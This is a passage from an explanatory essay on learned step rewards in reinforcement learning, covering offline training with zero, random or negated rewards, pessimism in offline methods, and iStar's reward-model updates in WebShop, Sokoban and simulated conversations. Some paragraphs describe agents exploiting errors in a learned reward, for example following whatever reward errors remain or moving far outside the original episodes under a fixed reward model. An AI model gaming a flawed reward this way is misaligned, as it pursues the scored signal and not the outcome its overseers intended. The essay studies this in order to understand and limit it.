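|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, fairly skilled policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Two-legged robot, fairly skilled policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Small maze, trips to random places | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Larger maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random actions | 160 | 85 | 86 |

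The walking robots hardly needed a reward, because the training method in the table imitates the data when the reward is zero everywhere. Imitating a fairly skilled policy works reasonably well. The maze data contain trips to many different places, so an agent that imitates them does not learn where to go. Shin and colleagues conclude that a high score on many of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a learned reward is good.

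In the mazes, where the reward mattered, learned rewards did fairly well. The researchers chose the pairs of short segments on which several reward models disagreed most, and a simulated judge compared them. After at most 15 comparisons in the small maze, the policy reached 93.5% of its performance with the true reward. It reached 86.4% in the larger maze. The segments were shorter than an episode and came from trips in many directions, so different movements rarely kept getting the same judgment for long.

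Imitation of the training data does not fully explain why policies trained on wrong rewards can do well. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on rewards that were zero, random or the exact opposite of the true ones. On the one-legged robot, these policies often did better than both the policy that produced the data and a policy that imitated that data. Some even beat policies trained on the true reward. The effect appeared with several training methods and on dozens of datasets.

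Offline training can produce a good policy from wrong rewards for two reasons. Offline methods are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data don't show. The data are also often biased in a helpful way, because people stop recording when something goes wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Episodes end early if the agent touches the lava, so the longest episodes reach the key. A pessimistic agent treats an early end as the worst result. It therefore heads for the key under any of the three wrong rewards, while an agent that merely imitates the data fails.

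Pessimism would have a similar effect in the example with A and B. The data contain no episode with B alone, so a pessimistic agent would avoid doing B alone or repeating it, however high its learned reward. The errors of −1.5 and +1.5 would still cancel. But the data contain no episode with A alone either, so the agent would also miss the best policy. It would do both steps, for a return of 1, even if the reward model had learned the true values.

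Varied data therefore helps a regression separate A from B, but it also gives a pessimistic agent more freedom to follow whatever reward errors remain. Li and colleagues note more generally that broader data improves the best policy available with a correct reward but can make training more sensitive to an incorrect one. They also warn that data can be biased in a harmful direction, so even the correct reward may lead to bad behaviour.

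Researchers can check for this protection before testing a learned reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first trains policies on zero, random and negated rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable if those policies do well. Without such a check, a good policy is weak evidence that the step rewards used to train it were right.

### Rewards that change with the policy

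iStar has no such protection from offline data, because its agent keeps making new attempts. Its step rewards come from comparisons of whole episodes, yet they improved the policy. Besides the gain in WebShop, Liu and colleagues report an increase from 86.3% to 91.7% in a visual version of Sokoban. Their third test is a set of simulated conversations in which the agent pursues a social goal. The paper gives the gains on its harder conversations as 14% and 48%, but the scores rose only from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale.

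One of their further tests suggests that the improvement did not come from correct step rewards. Sokoban has its own reward for each step, which the researchers used in place of the learned one. In single runs, training on outcomes alone gave a success rate of 85.9%, adding the game's step rewards gave 87.5%, and adding the learned step rewards instead gave 93.0%. The learned reward may have helped more because it resembled an advantage, but no one measured whether iStar's step scores were accurate as rewards or as advantages.

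Several features of iStar limit the damage from wrong step scores. The agent still gets separate credit for the outcome, so a step that scores well but leads to failure also receives a penalty. When Liu and colleagues instead added the step scores to the outcome before calculating credit, success in WebShop fell from 89.1% to 81.3%, again in single runs. iStar also subtracts the average step score across a group of attempts, which removes any constant error. It doesn't add the scores of later steps to a step's credit, so an agent can't increase that credit by collecting small positive scores afterward.

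iStar's most important feature is probably that it updates the reward model throughout training, using the agent's latest attempts. Suppose the reward model starts by giving A and B 0.5 each, and the agent begins to try B alone. Those attempts have a true return of −1, so they lose most comparisons with attempts that contain neither step, and the next update lowers the reward for B. Tien and colleagues' robots had none of these checks. They trained against a fixed reward model, without separate credit for success, and could move far outside the original episodes. The coverage theorems allow for large errors in that situation.

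Updating the reward model corrects overrated steps more reliably than underrated ones. The agent takes an overrated step more often, so new comparisons soon provide evidence of its true value. But if the reward model gives repairs −1 instead of +2, the agent makes fewer of them, and each new batch of attempts contains less evidence for correcting the mistake. Once the agent stops making repairs altogether, its own attempts provide none.
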